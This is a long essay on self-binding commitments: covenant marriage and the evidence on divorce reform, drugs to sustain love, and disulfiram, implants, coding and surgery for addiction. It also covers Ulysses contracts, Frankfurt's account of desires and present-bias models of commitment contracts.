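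A ground for divorce helps only a spouse who can prove it. In the ABA Journal, the Phoenix lawyer Marlene Pontrelli describes a covenant marriage case involving alleged emotional abuse. The court dismissed it and told the couple to live apart for two years, although Arizona lists emotional abuse as a ground. Another lawyer, Holly Davis, recalls that the older fault-based divorce system encouraged perjury by couples desperate to divorce.

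### Who chooses a covenant

Very few couples choose covenant marriage. Louisiana issued 390,893 marriage licences from 1997 to 2007, and 4,112 of them, about one in a hundred, were for covenant marriages, Religion News Service reported. That figure excludes existing marriages converted to covenant marriages, which the state did not count. In Arkansas, about 600 of the first hundred thousand or so couples chose the covenant, according to the sociologist Andrew Cherlin's chapter *How American Family Life Is Different*. Maricopa in Arizona recorded 558 covenant marriages and 128,500 ordinary ones between 2020 and 2025.

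Few couples chose covenant marriage, partly because many people had not heard of it. Brinig and Nock describe a 1998 Gallup poll of 540 Louisiana adults in which only 43 per cent had. Some county clerks advised couples against it or failed to hand out the brochure. Katherine Spaht, a law professor who helped draft the Louisiana law, blamed the clergy for not promoting it. The state's Catholic bishops had declined to take a side because, they said, every marriage ought to be a covenant for life.

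Ignorance cannot fully explain why so few couples choose covenant marriage, since 81 per cent of the people in the poll who had heard of it and formed a view thought it a good idea. If people marry for the sake of commitment, as Matouschek and Rasul found, it is odd that about 99 per cent turn down a stronger commitment when the same office offers it. Perhaps an ordinary marriage already commits most couples as much as they want. Strotz's explanation of why self-binding is rare also fits, since people who are unsure what they will want will give something up to keep their options open.

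The choice can also put pressure on the more reluctant partner. Where only one kind of marriage exists, people can marry without revealing much about how they feel about divorce. Where there are two, someone who prefers the ordinary kind may have to explain why. This could lead to a useful conversation, which was one purpose of the Louisiana law. It could also lead people to accept a covenant because refusing would look like doubt, and agreeing for that reason is hardly self-binding.

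Covenant couples seem to have stronger marriages, but they differed from other newlyweds from the start. Brinig and Nock report that they were more religious, more politically conservative and slightly better educated. They were less likely to have lived together before the wedding, had more support from the people around them, and argued with less sarcasm and hostility. After two years, they treated the marriage almost as a third party with interests of its own, their family incomes had grown faster, and they were more satisfied. Brinig and Nock argue that choosing the covenant changed the couples in ways that their earlier differences do not explain.

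That may be true, but the survey cannot establish it. Nobody assigned couples to covenant marriage at random, and those willing to give up an easy divorce probably differ from others in ways that no questionnaire about religion and income would detect. *Marriage Matters Panel Survey of Newlywed Couples, 1998-2004, Louisiana*, by Nock, Sanchez and Wright, collected its first answers three to six months after the wedding, when a covenant could already have had an effect.

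Covenant couples divorced less often during the survey, but a law that makes people wait two years instead of six months will lower the number of divorces in the first few years even if just as many couples eventually divorce. Some may also have divorced elsewhere, since a spouse can escape the restrictions by moving to another state. Most of the gap probably comes from this delay and from differences in who chooses covenant marriage, though the vow may also have some real effect on how couples treat each other.

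Legislators in other states have proposed similar laws despite low take-up. A 2025 Oklahoma bill that would have given covenant couples a $2,500 tax credit failed in committee. A Texas bill would have gone further by allowing no-fault divorce only if both spouses agreed and completed counselling, according to Latin Times. In Tennessee, a covenant marriage bill failed in the Senate on 1 April 2026, according to LegiList's *SB 737*. A Missouri bill introduced the same year would require eight hours of counselling before the wedding, and two years apart plus forty hours of counselling before a divorce, according to the lawyer Antonio Jimenez. Forty hours would be a substantial obstacle for a spouse who has little money or whose partner will not attend.

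### What easier divorce changed

The spread of unilateral divorce gives better evidence than covenant marriage about the harm of restricting divorce, because it affected everyone in a state, not only the couples who asked for it. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2006) compared states that introduced unilateral divorce at different times with states that had not. It found that suicide among women fell by between 8 and 16 per cent after the change, with no clear effect on men. Domestic violence fell by about 30 per cent, and the number of women murdered by their partners fell by about 10 per cent.

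Some of that decline would come from people leaving violent marriages. But Stevenson and Wolfers also expected a benefit to people who stayed, because a husband who knows that his wife can leave has a reason to treat her better. The option to leave can therefore protect people who never use it, and counting only those who ask to leave misses what the others lose when leaving becomes impossible.

Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. The domestic violence figure comes from two national surveys, in 1976 and 1985, so it cannot show year-to-year changes. *Until Death Do You Part* (Thomas Dee, 2003) found no detectable effect on the number of wives killed, but an increase of about 21 per cent in the number of husbands killed by their wives. Andrew Goodman-Bacon reanalysed the suicide data in 2021 and found that the size of the fall depended a good deal on the statistical method.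 Evidence from Spain, which made divorce easier in 2005, gives some support to the result on violence. Jorge Brassiolo compared married couples there with unmarried couples, whom the reform did not affect, and found that conflict between spouses fell by roughly 30 per cent.

Easier divorce also led couples to invest less in their marriages, as the commitment account predicts. Stevenson (2007), in *The Impact of Divorce Laws on Marriage-Specific Capital*, used census data from 1970 and 1980 to study couples in the first two years of marriage. In states with unilateral divorce, they were about 10 per cent less likely to be supporting a spouse through education, about 6 per cent less likely to have a child, and about 8 per cent more likely to have both spouses working full-time. These couples were protecting themselves in case the marriage failed, though this may have been wise for those who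 would have parted anyway.

Unilateral divorce may also have harmed children. Jonathan Gruber (2004), in *Is Making Divorce Easier Bad for Children?*, found that adults who had grown up under unilateral divorce laws had less education and lower family incomes, and were more likely to die by suicide. A parent's promise to stay married is partly for the children, who had no say in it and cannot release the parent from it.

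When divorce is easy, many couples invest a little less in their marriages, while a smaller number of people escape violence or despair. An extra year of medical school fees seems unlikely to outweigh a life, so the case for banning divorce entirely looks weak. This doesn't mean that every obstacle to divorce is harmful. The reforms removed one spouse's power to veto the divorce, a much stronger obstacle than a waiting period, and the same evidence on investment suggests that couples benefit from knowing that neither will leave after a bad week. Arizona's covenant marriage is meant to preserve both investment and escape through a delay and exceptions for abuse. Its success depends on how quickly an abused spouse can use those exceptions.

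### Contentment with what cannot be undone

Someone who favours permanence might answer that people are more likely to make the best of a situation when they know they cannot leave it. The best-known evidence comes from Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert's *Decisions and Revisions* (2002). Photography students made prints of their own pictures, chose one to keep and gave up another. Some had several days to change their minds, while others had to make a final choice. Students who could still swap liked their print less than those who could not. Other students predicted that the chance to swap would make no difference to how they felt.

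In further experiments, Gilbert and Ebert found that people usually come to prefer whatever they have chosen, but that the chance to change their minds interferes with this. Most of the students still wanted that chance, even though it would make them less happy. If spouses behave the same way, the option of an easy divorce could make some marriages less satisfying, even for couples who never use it.

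Later work is consistent with these findings, although much of it extends the original experiments instead of repeating them exactly. Lottie Bullens and colleagues (2011), in *Keeping One's Options Open*, found that people who had made a reversible decision kept thinking about the alternatives, which left them less working memory for other tasks. Rebecca Hafner and colleagues (2012), in *Spoilt for Choice*, linked the lower satisfaction with reversible decisions to thoughts about what might have been. The mechanism is plausible, but a spouse, unlike a photograph, can be violent or stop speaking to their partner. The fall in suicide after divorce reform suggests that some people trapped in a marriage do not come to like it.

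Even if permanence did make most people more content, their contentment would not show that they had chosen well. Gilbert and Ebert assigned students to the two conditions at random, so the prints in one group should have been about as good as those in the other. The extra liking came from the finality of the choice and was not evidence of the print's quality. A student who had kept the other print would presumably have grown fond of that one.

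The same caution applies to a couple who say after twenty years that a covenant marriage was the best decision of their lives. They may be right. But if being unable to leave easily would have made them fonder of almost any tolerable spouse, they cannot tell from their fondness whether they married the right person. The fondness is still a benefit of permanence, because being happy with one's spouse is a large part of a good marriage, and a person deciding whether to bind herself may reasonably look forward to it. She should not take other couples' satisfaction as proof that a covenant would suit her.

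### Drugs that sustain love

Covenant couples in Louisiana promise to "love, honor, and care for one another" for the rest of their lives. They can decide to care for each other, but they can't continue to love each other simply by deciding to. Divorce law can't secure that part of the promise, because it can keep a couple married without preserving their affection.

In *Neuroenhancement of Love and Marriage*, Julian Savulescu and Anders Sandberg (2008) suggested that couples might one day take drugs, including hormones, to keep up their desire or attachment, much as they already use wine, holidays and counselling. They drew on research that divides love into lust, attraction and attachment, each with a partly different chemistry. Much of the work on attachment used voles. Prairie voles form lasting pairs while some closely related species do not, and the difference seemed to depend on how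 their brains respond to the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin.

Brian Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu (2012) developed the proposal in *Natural Selection, Childrearing, and the Ethics of Marriage (and Divorce)*. They argued that human psychology evolved in conditions very unlike modern life and is poorly suited to decades of monogamy. Couples who value a lasting marriage could use drugs to bring their feelings into line with that value. Earp and his co-authors thought this should usually be the couple's choice, but that parents might sometimes have an obligation to take the drugs for their children's sake.

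The science is far from supporting such an obligation. Beate Ditzen and colleagues gave 47 couples either an oxytocin spray or a placebo before they discussed a subject they disagreed on. Couples who had taken oxytocin behaved more positively towards each other, but a single conversation is weak evidence about a marriage of forty years. In 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues reported that prairie voles bred without working oxytocin receptors still formed pairs, so even in animals, oxytocin's role in bonding is less simple than it looked.

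Covenant marriage makes leaving harder for a man who wants to go, whereas a drug that worked would stop him from wanting to. His wife would no longer live with someone who stays only because of the waiting period, but she might object that he stays because of the drug and not because of anything about her. In *Love Troubles* (2015), Sven Nyholm similarly argues that people want a partner's attachment for its own sake and want it to come from the partner's own dispositions. A drug might secure the useful effects of love, such as a stable home, without supplying that kind of attachment.

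When a drug affects love, what matters is whether the feeling can still respond to the person it is about. One defense of such drugs is that love depends on brain chemistry anyway, so they add nothing foreign. But trust also depends on brain chemistry, and a pill that made a woman trust her accountant whatever he did with her money would not be a harmless aid to trust.

Savulescu and Sandberg's better reply is that a couple could use a drug to support a love that began without it and that both value. A tired father who has stopped noticing what he likes about his wife might notice it again if a drug made him less irritable. If he endorses the change and his affection still depends on how she treats him, it is hard to say why the result is less authentic than the effect of a good holiday. The objection has more force against a drug that would keep him just as attached if she became cruel.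 In *If I Could Just Stop Loving You* (2013), Earp and colleagues recognised that attachment can outlast any reason for it, and considered drugs that might weaken a person's bond to a violent partner.

The risk also depends on how long each dose lasts. A husband who takes a pill every morning has to decide again each day, unless the pill also makes him want to keep taking it, as a loyalty edit in a digital mind might. He and his wife can stop for a few months and find out how they feel without it. A single permanent treatment would make that test impossible and remove any doubts that might have led them to try it.

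## Disulfiram, implants and surgery for addiction

Treatments for people who want to stop drinking or using heroin differ in how easily they can be undone. A drinker can stop taking tablets at any time. An implant under the skin works for months unless someone cuts it out, and nobody can restore brain tissue that a surgeon has destroyed. The treatments also differ in whether they reduce craving. Disulfiram, the oldest drug for alcohol dependence, makes people ill if they drink, but they may want a drink as much as ever. Other drugs weaken the craving for as long as people take them, and surgeons in Russia and China have tried to remove it permanently.

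### How disulfiram works

The liver turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, which is toxic. An enzyme called aldehyde dehydrogenase then turns the acetaldehyde into acetic acid, which the body easily disposes of. Disulfiram disables this enzyme. If someone taking it drinks alcohol, the acetaldehyde in his blood may reach five to ten times the usual level, according to the American label text in NDCList's *Disulfiram Tablet*. Within about ten minutes his face flushes, his heart races, and he feels sick and may vomit. The reaction usually lasts an hour or more, and in rare cases it has killed people.

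Disulfiram keeps working after the drinker stops taking it. About a fifth of the drug stays in the body for one to two weeks, according to eMedicine, and the enzyme molecules it has disabled never recover, so his liver has to make new ones. He can stop taking the tablets on Monday without anyone's permission, but he may not be able to drink safely until the following week or the one after. A craving that lasts an evening will usually pass before the drug wears off. This delay works much like the two-week wait at the Denver clinic.

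Disulfiram can deter only people who know they are taking it. The official warning, which DrugCentral reproduces, forbids doctors to give it without the patient's full knowledge and tells them to instruct relatives accordingly. Relatives can be tempted to give it secretly. One of the sixty South African doctors in van Zyl's *Doctors’ views of disulfiram and their response to relapse in alcohol-dependent patients* (2016) said it is dangerous to slip the drug into someone's porridge. A man who takes disulfiram unknowingly has not bound himself to anything, and he will drink as usual and become ill.

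### Why blind trials miss a deterrent

*Disulfiram Efficacy in the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence* (Skinner, Lahmek and colleagues, 2014) combined 22 randomised trials totalling 2,414 patients. It measured the drug's benefit in standard deviations, where 0.5 counts as a medium effect and 0.8 as a large one. Disulfiram did better than the alternatives by 0.70 in open-label trials, where patients know which treatment they are getting, but the difference was 0.01 in blind trials, where patients do not know whether they have the drug or a placebo.

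Skinner and colleagues had predicted this pattern because of how disulfiram works, though with most drugs it would suggest that the benefit came from the hopes of patients and doctors. Disulfiram keeps people sober because they are afraid of what will happen if they drink. In a blind trial, the researchers must warn everyone that their tablets might make alcohol dangerous, so the patients on placebo are afraid too. If fear keeps both groups sober, comparing them cannot show how much the fear helped. A suspicious patient can also find out which tablets he has by taking a small drink.

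This is a good explanation of why blind trials find no effect, but it does not make the open trials more reliable. Patients who know they are getting the real treatment may under-report their drinking, and researchers who believe in the treatment may be inclined to accept those reports. Six of the 22 trials met none of the six quality criteria that Skinner and colleagues applied, and one group in India ran five of the open trials. Some unfavourable trials also seem to have gone unpublished, although correcting for this reduced the open-label effect only from 0.70 to 0.65.

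A trial could test the role of fear by comparing patients given a fake that they believe is disulfiram with patients who know they are not taking the drug. A 1986 trial of 605 American veterans came close to this. One group took a normal daily dose and another took a dose too small to have any effect, and both groups believed they were on disulfiram. A third group knew they were not. If fear keeps patients abstinent, the first two groups should have done equally well, and better than the third. But only about a fifth of the men stayed abstinent for the year, with or without the full dose.

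But only about a fifth of them had taken their tablets reliably, and disulfiram can't deter someone who isn't taking it. *A Novel ALDH2 Inhibitor for the Treatment of Alcohol Use Disorder* (Marshall, Fowlie and Sabouni, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of those who did take them stayed abstinent, against 8 per cent of the rest. That gap doesn't settle whether the drug works either, because people who are determined to stop drinking are also more likely to take their tablets.

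### Supervised tablets

The easiest way to defeat disulfiram is to stop taking it. One of van Zyl's doctors complained that patients throw the tablets away. Many clinics therefore have a nurse or relative watch the patient swallow each dose. Skinner and colleagues found an effect size of 0.82 in open-label trials with supervision. Without supervision, the effect size was 0.26, which was too small to rule out chance.

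Supervision also brings company and encouragement, which might help people stay sober regardless of the drug. But ten of the trials also supervised the comparison group, and disulfiram still did better in eight of them. Käypä hoito's *Disulfiram for alcohol dependence*, an evidence summary for Finland's national treatment guidelines, rates the evidence for supervised disulfiram B, the second-highest grade. That seems fair, since the best evidence for disulfiram has to come from open trials.

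A man who takes his tablets alone has to bind himself again every morning, and he is least likely to do it on the day he most needs to. Under supervision he can still refuse, but he has to do so in front of someone, so an obligation, or at least the prospect of an awkward conversation, adds to the drug's deterrent effect. Supervision doesn't always work. Another of van Zyl's doctors handed out the pills personally and telephoned a patient at work to come and collect them. The patient came for three mornings and then disappeared.

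More recently, Schallenberg, Vogel‐Blaschka and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Disulfiram as Adjunct to Addiction‐Focused Treatment*, reviewed the records of all 45 patients who took supervised disulfiram at a university clinic in Dresden between 2011 and 2023. These were severe cases, with an average of about twenty earlier hospital stays. Half stayed abstinent for at least a year after starting. Most patients were also in psychotherapy and self-help groups, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the drug. The most common way to relapse was to stop taking disulfiram first.

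Schallenberg and colleagues also found that patients who reported craving stayed sober about as long as those who did not. They suggest that disulfiram may break the usual link between craving and drinking. The clinic did not measure craving in a standard way, and 45 patients are too few to rule out a real difference. Still, we would expect this result from a drug that prevents drinking without reducing craving.

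In their letter about the study, *Disulfiram Treatment for Alcohol Abuse*, Brewer and Streel (2025), two long-standing advocates of the drug, welcome the findings but object that Schallenberg and colleagues overlooked decades of earlier work on supervision. They also object to the word "aversive", because most patients never drink while taking disulfiram and so never have the reaction. The drug deters them as speed cameras deter drivers, most of whom slow down without ever having paid a fine. They also compare disulfiram with a programme for repeat drunk drivers, who must pass a breath test every morning and evening or spend the night in jail. Over 99 per cent of the tests were negative, and 53 per cent of the offenders never failed one.

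An aversive treatment would make a man dislike alcohol by repeatedly making him ill, so it would change what he wants. A deterrent such as disulfiram leaves his tastes alone and gives him a reason not to act on them, like the financial penalties people sometimes set themselves. Brewer and Streel think his wants may still change later, because a year or two of ordinary life without alcohol gives him practice in new habits, which can last after he stops taking the tablets. But he has to practise them himself, and he can notice along the way whether he likes the person he is becoming.

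### Drugs that weaken the craving

Other tablets act on the desire to drink. *Medications for the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence* (Stokłosa, Więckiewicz and colleagues, 2023) describes three that European regulators have approved. Acamprosate acts on chemical signalling in the brain and seems to reduce craving and the discomfort of withdrawal. Naltrexone makes alcohol less rewarding by blocking opioid receptors, which contribute to the pleasure of drinking. Nalmefene works similarly, and some patients take it only when they feel they need it.

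Acamprosate and naltrexone make very mild value edits, if a craving counts as something a person wants. Marshall and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that put the effect on craving at 0.03 standard deviations for acamprosate and 0.14 for naltrexone, both well below what usually counts as a small effect. They work for a company that is developing a competitor, but the analysis was not theirs. The edits are easy to reverse because the drugs wear off.

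Marshall and colleagues hope to turn a relative of disulfiram into an injection that lasts for a week, a month or longer. American regulators allowed a first trial in humans in September 2025. The researchers argue that the injection would prevent patients from stopping treatment on impulse and give them time to think about staying sober. This familiar argument for delay is strong for an injection that lasts a week. But the longer the injection lasts, the more often it will bind people who have thought about it and still want to stop treatment.

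### Disulfiram implants and "coding"

In *Disulfiram Implant*, a 1974 trial report, Whyte and O'Brien explained that disulfiram had been of limited use because patients could easily stop taking it and start drinking again. An implant under the skin seemed to solve this problem by removing the daily decision to take the drug.

It is doubtful that the implants release enough of the drug to have an effect. *Neuromodulatory Treatments for Alcohol Use Disorder* describes a trial that followed 120 volunteers for two years after they received implants with different doses. Every group drank less than before, but higher doses did not work better, and no group had significantly more reactions to alcohol than another. In a 1990 experiment, six healthy people with one-gram implants received alcohol through a drip and later by mouth, and none showed signs of the reaction. When the implants do work, it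 seems to be because patients believe in them.

Russian doctors have made this belief into a treatment of its own, popularly called "coding". *The efficacy of a brief intervention in reducing hazardous drinking* describes one version, in which the doctor persuades the patient that he has received a substance that will make him very ill if he drinks. In another, the doctor convinces him that the treatment has altered his brain. Men interviewed for *Social Factors Influencing Russian Male Alcohol Use over the Life Course* who had been through coding generally believed that it lasted a few years. Some drank before the period ended, after an accident or a bereavement, and those who completed it went back to drinking afterwards.

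A coded man asked to be made afraid of drinking, and he is afraid, so in one sense he has what he wanted. But he cannot weigh the risk of a drink, because his doctor has misled him about it. He also doesn't know that learning the truth would free him at once. Because an honest explanation would stop the procedure from working, coding cannot meet the usual standard of informed consent, even if many of its patients would have agreed to some sort of trick. The survey *Bioethical differences between drug addiction treatment professionals* found that specialists inside and outside Russia differed significantly over the need for informed consent and over whether compulsory treatment is permissible.

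Losing this belief can also be dangerous. A man who drinks on an ineffective implant and feels fine will conclude that the warnings were empty, and may then ignore them when he has real disulfiram in his blood. Kondratavičiūtė, Banionis and colleagues (2025), in *Sudden Unexpected Death and Alcohol Addiction*, report on a death in Lithuania involving disulfiram.

### Naltrexone implants

Naltrexone implants do contain enough of the drug to have an effect. Naltrexone occupies the brain's opioid receptors, so someone with an implant can still inject heroin but will get little or no high from it while the implant works. *Naltrexone Implant for Opioid Use Disorder*, a 2021 review, reports that some designs work for up to six months, though American regulators had not approved them at the time.

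Trials of naltrexone implants are encouraging. In St Petersburg, researchers gave 100 people who used both heroin and amphetamines either a naltrexone implant or a placebo, according to *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist*. After ten weeks, 52 per cent of the naltrexone group were still in treatment, compared with 28 per cent of the placebo group. Urine was free of opioids in 52 per cent of the naltrexone group and 20 per cent of the placebo group. *Opioid-related treatment, interventions, and outcomes among incarcerated persons* describes a Norwegian trial in which 44 prisoners started either naltrexone implants or methadone, a long-acting opioid that replaces heroin, a month before their release. Six months later, about 70 per cent of the implant group were still in treatment, compared with 24 per cent of the methadone group, but similar numbers in each group had gone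 back to prison.

The Norwegian result is unusual. *The effects of naltrexone on retention in treatment and being opioid-free* cites an analysis of many trials, which found that people on naltrexone in its various forms were only about 59 per cent as likely to stay in treatment as people on methadone. Implants and injections do better than tablets, though, as one would expect if the daily decision to take a tablet is the weak point.

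Blocking a drug's reward doesn't necessarily remove the wish for it. *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons* summarises two reviews of long-acting naltrexone. In one, people who received it felt less *need* for heroin than people on placebo, but did not differ significantly in how much they *wanted* it. In the other, people with implants took more non-opioid drugs than people on tablets. Some of them apparently still wanted to get high and used other drugs to do so.

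### When a patient asks for removal

A man who regrets agreeing to tablets can stop taking them, and nobody would force him to swallow one, but if he has an implant, he needs someone to cut it out. A doctor can hold him to his earlier decision by doing nothing, as Ulysses' crew did, but the drug continues to act on his body every day without his present consent.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser examines such implants in *Precommitment Devices* (2020), alongside psychiatric directives, which some patients use to arrange their own future treatment. She notes that American research rules require scientists to tell participants that they may leave a trial at any time. The consent form for a Russian trial of naltrexone implants included the same right. It also strongly advised participants not to try to remove the implant themselves, and told anyone who wanted it out to make an appointment with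 staff "to discuss the situation". Participants had to pass a quiz on the study before signing.

The form mentioned self-removal for good reason. Dresser cites reports from Australia and the United States of patients who wanted drugs so badly that they cut out their own implants, or tried to. A clinic that refuses every request for removal may drive some patients to do the same. Removal is also dangerous because people lose their tolerance for opioids while they are off them, so a dose of heroin that a patient used to take every day may now be fatal.

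Patients can ask to have an implant removed for very different reasons. One wants heroin tonight, and another has decided after a month's thought that methadone would suit him better. A third has broken his leg and needs morphine, which the implant will block. The risk of needing opioids is foreseeable, and *A Membrane‐Centric Plasma Lipidomic Signature of Response to Long‐Acting Naltrexone* describes a recent Chinese trial of naltrexone implants for drinkers that excluded anyone who expected to need them. The doctor often cannot tell the first patient from the second by listening to them, since a patient who wants heroin has every reason to say he wants methadone.

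A short wait separates removal requests made during a craving from those that reflect a settled wish fairly well, without anyone having to judge who is sincere. If the clinic agrees to remove an implant a week or two after a request, with an exception for medical emergencies, most people who ask during a craving will have time to reconsider, and people with a settled wish will lose only a week or two. Requiring an appointment to discuss the request could provide this wait, as long as the staff do eventually remove the implant. If the clinic kept scheduling further discussions, it would make the binding irrevocable without telling anyone.

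### Surgery and gene therapy

Some surgeons have tried to end craving itself by destroying the brain tissue they thought caused it. In St Petersburg, Sviatoslav Medvedev and colleagues regarded heroin addiction as a kind of obsession, so they froze small areas of the cingulate cortex on both sides of the brain, where surgeons had long operated for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. In 2003 they described 348 patients and reported that roughly six in ten of those followed for two years had given up drugs. The operations had stopped in 2002, after a former patient went to court.

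Chinese surgeons chose a different target, the nucleus accumbens, which helps to make rewards feel worth pursuing. Guodong Gao and colleagues in Xi'an began destroying it on both sides of the brain in 2000, and other hospitals soon offered the operation. Hundreds of people had undergone it by November 2004, when China's Ministry of Health stopped hospitals from selling it as a routine treatment but still allowed research. *Time* reported in 2012 on a five-year follow-up of sixty patients. About 47 per cent had stayed off drugs throughout, but 21 per cent had memory problems and 18 per cent had weakened motivation, including, for some, a loss of sexual desire.

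Without a comparison group, nobody knows how many of the 47 per cent would have stopped without the operation. People who agree to brain surgery, and whose families often pay for it, are probably unusually determined to quit. Even if the operation accounts for most of the successes, it failed for about half the patients, and their loss of brain tissue was permanent. Several research teams have since tried stimulating the same area with implanted electrodes. This also involves brain surgery, but a doctor can switch the current off if the patient loses interest in his children as well as in heroin.

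The side effects arise partly because the brain tissue that makes heroin attractive also helps to make food, sex and work attractive. A person who asks a surgeon to remove one craving therefore risks losing much that he wants to keep. He may also find it hard to notice what he has lost, because an operation that makes him care less about most things may make him care less about the loss as well.

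Gene therapy could one day make similar changes without destroying tissue, and researchers have so far tried two approaches in animals. In Chile, María Elena Ocaranza and colleagues (2008) took rats bred to like alcohol and used a virus to reduce the enzyme that disulfiram blocks. The rats drank about half as much for roughly a month. The treatment is in effect a long-acting deterrent, and it resembles an inherited trait. Marshall and colleagues note that some people, mainly of East Asian descent, have a version of the enzyme that works poorly or not at all, and they flush when they drink.

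Matthew Ford and colleagues (2023) targeted the desire for alcohol instead. They injected four of eight male macaques that had become heavy drinkers with a gene for a growth factor that supports cells producing dopamine, a chemical central to motivation. Over the following year, whenever the researchers reintroduced alcohol after a period without it, the treated monkeys drank over 90 per cent less than the other four. They also drank less water and lost weight, so here too the change seems to have spread beyond alcohol. The gene is meant to keep working indefinitely, and there is no established way to remove it.

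A permanent deterrent would leave a person still wanting to drink, but the second approach, if it worked in humans, could end both the drinking and the wish to drink.

### Andreou's case for Ulysses contracts

A Ulysses contract is an agreement that others will hold a person to an earlier decision even if that person later objects. Andreou doubts that resolute people need binding devices, but in *Making a Clean Break* (2008) she argues that such contracts have an important place in dealing with addiction. Her argument concerns self-destructive behaviour that arises from the structure of a person's preferences. Dresser points out that Andreou defends informal agreements, not ones that a court would enforce.

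In several other works, Andreou has analysed a pattern of preferences that can cause this kind of trouble. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man wears a device that gives him a constant electric current. Each week he can permanently turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000. Each increase is too small to feel, so each week it makes sense to take the money. Eventually he is in agony and would give back every dollar to return to the start. Drinking can work in the same way. One more evening in the bar makes no noticeable difference to a man's liver or his marriage, so every evening he prefers to drink tonight and stop tomorrow, and after ten years he has ruined both.

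He need not be confused or compelled on any of those evenings. He may be right that one more would do no harm, so resolving to think more clearly will not help him. He has to settle the whole series at once, by picking a stopping point and having someone hold him to it. When his friends refuse to let him drink one evening, they can point to his own view of the whole series. On this account, they are not simply siding with the sober man against the thirsty one, who also prefers a life in which he stops.

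The argument is persuasive for short bindings and for people who really do have both preferences. It doesn't apply to someone who has considered the whole series and accepted it. A man of seventy may decide, after careful thought, that he prefers his evenings at the bar to a few more years of life. If he says so, his friends can no longer claim to be acting on his view of the whole series.

Bell (2015), in *Thwarting the diseased will*, objects that Ulysses contracts depend on dividing a person into a rational present self and an irrational future one. She argues that this division reinforces a particular picture of addiction and makes it look natural. Her criticism applies to much writing about addiction, which tends to attribute the later self's choices to the disease. Andreou's argument doesn't need that picture, because Andreou locates the fault in how a person's preferences combine rather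 than in one of two selves.

Others doubt whether an addicted person can consent to treatment. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan has argued that craving takes away autonomy, and that temporarily forcing treatment on addicts might restore it. Dresser cites Caplan's argument together with a reply by Wayne Hall and colleagues, who urged caution about using long-acting naltrexone under legal pressure. If Caplan is right, his argument would justify much more than Ulysses contracts, because doctors could treat patients whether or not they had ever asked for it.

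It also fits poorly with how deterrents work. If craving removed all control, people would drink whatever the consequences, yet more than half of the drunk drivers in Brewer and Streel's example never failed a test. The philosopher Hanna Pickard, whom Dresser also cites, points to similar evidence that addicted people keep some control over their drug use. That control helps disulfiram work, but it also makes a later request to stop harder to dismiss. A man who can respond to the threat of nausea can presumably respond to other reasons too, and his wish to have the implant removed may be such a response.

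Craving is unlikely to make someone agree to an implant, since it gives them a reason to refuse. Pressure from other people is a more serious worry. Eight of van Zyl's doctors said they prescribed disulfiram when the patient, the family or an employer asked for it. One of the Russian men who had undergone coding explained that his wife had been nagging him about it. Russia also bans methadone, so a heroin user there may accept a naltrexone implant partly because he cannot get the treatment he would prefer. Advice from a worried wife doesn't invalidate consent, and it may be good advice. But when a man agrees to an implant to keep his job, his employer is partly responsible for the binding, and the man should be able to reconsider once his job is no longer at risk.

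### Disowned cravings and held values

Even if people can legitimately remove a craving for heroin, it doesn't follow that they can remove anything else they want on the same grounds. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it, which helps to explain why. He imagined two people with the same physical addiction, both of whom want the drug. One hates his addiction, wants to be free of it, and takes the drug in spite of himself. The other is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade.

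Suppose the unwilling addict takes a treatment that ends his craving. He still has the values that led him to ask for it, such as caring about his health and his daughter's trust, and he can use them to judge whether the treatment was worth it. If it has made him listless or forgetful, he can recognize that he has lost something he cares about and say so. If he is content, that is some evidence that the treatment was worth it, because the treatment did not produce the standards he is judging by.

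Suppose a woman removes her concern for her brother, who has been a burden to her for years. That concern would have counted against the change when she came to judge it. Once it is gone, she may find that her life is calmer and nothing seems to be missing, and she would find this whether or not she had done something terrible. This can happen even if her memory and reasoning are intact.

A craving also differs from a value in how it responds to reasons. The unwilling addict has conclusive reasons not to take heroin but still craves it. The woman's concern for her brother rests partly on a belief that he matters, which she could reconsider if she learned that he had been lying to her or decided that he would manage better without her help. If she needs a drug because no argument will change her mind, that may be a sign that she still thinks he matters.

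The line between cravings and values isn't always clear. A person raised among bigots may feel a disgust that she knows is baseless and would be glad to lose. It looks like a value from outside, but she disowns it as the addict disowns his craving. A drinker may half value his drinking, for the company or the stories. People can also disown a desire because others have taught them to be ashamed of it. In the twentieth century, many gay men asked doctors to rid them of their attraction to other men, and some doctors tried, using drugs, electric shocks and even brain surgery. Those men sincerely rejected their desires, but their rejection came largely from other people's contempt, and many who lived to see the contempt fade were glad the treatments had failed.

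Someone's rejection of a desire is therefore a good reason to help him weaken it, but not enough to justify making the change permanent. Often only time will show whether he would still reject it without pressure from his family or the law. Frankfurt's willing addict, by contrast, wants to keep his craving. He will sincerely refuse every treatment, but the drug itself may have shaped his wish to refuse.

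## Commitment contracts for saving and quitting smoking

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to convents or covenant marriages, so it is hard to tell whether people who bind themselves for life have chosen well. Smaller commitments, such as commitment contracts, are easier to study. A person who signs one agrees to lose money, or to lose access to it for a while, if she does not reach a goal such as saving for school fees or quitting smoking. Economists have offered these contracts to randomly chosen people and compared them with people who received no offer. The results are the best available evidence on whether people who ask to be bound can judge what will help them.

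### Present bias and the size of a penalty

Economists now usually model the present bias that Strotz described with a formula that Laibson made popular in the 1990s. If a person will get u₀ today, u₁ tomorrow, u₂ the day after and so on, she values the whole series today at

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

δ (delta) has the same role as Strotz's constant *k*, so discounting by δ alone never leads anyone to abandon a plan. β (beta) reduces the weight a person gives to everything that happens after today. She will keep to her plans if β is 1, but a lower β means she is present-biased and may change her mind when the day comes.

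Suppose a man has a tax form to fill in on Tuesday. It will take him 6 units of effort that day and bring a refund worth 10 on Wednesday. His β is 0.5 and his δ is 1. On Monday, both the effort and the refund are in the future, so he halves both, and filling in the form is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6), or +2. On Tuesday, he feels the effort in full but still halves the refund. Filling in the form is now worth −6 + 5, or −1, so he doesn't do it.

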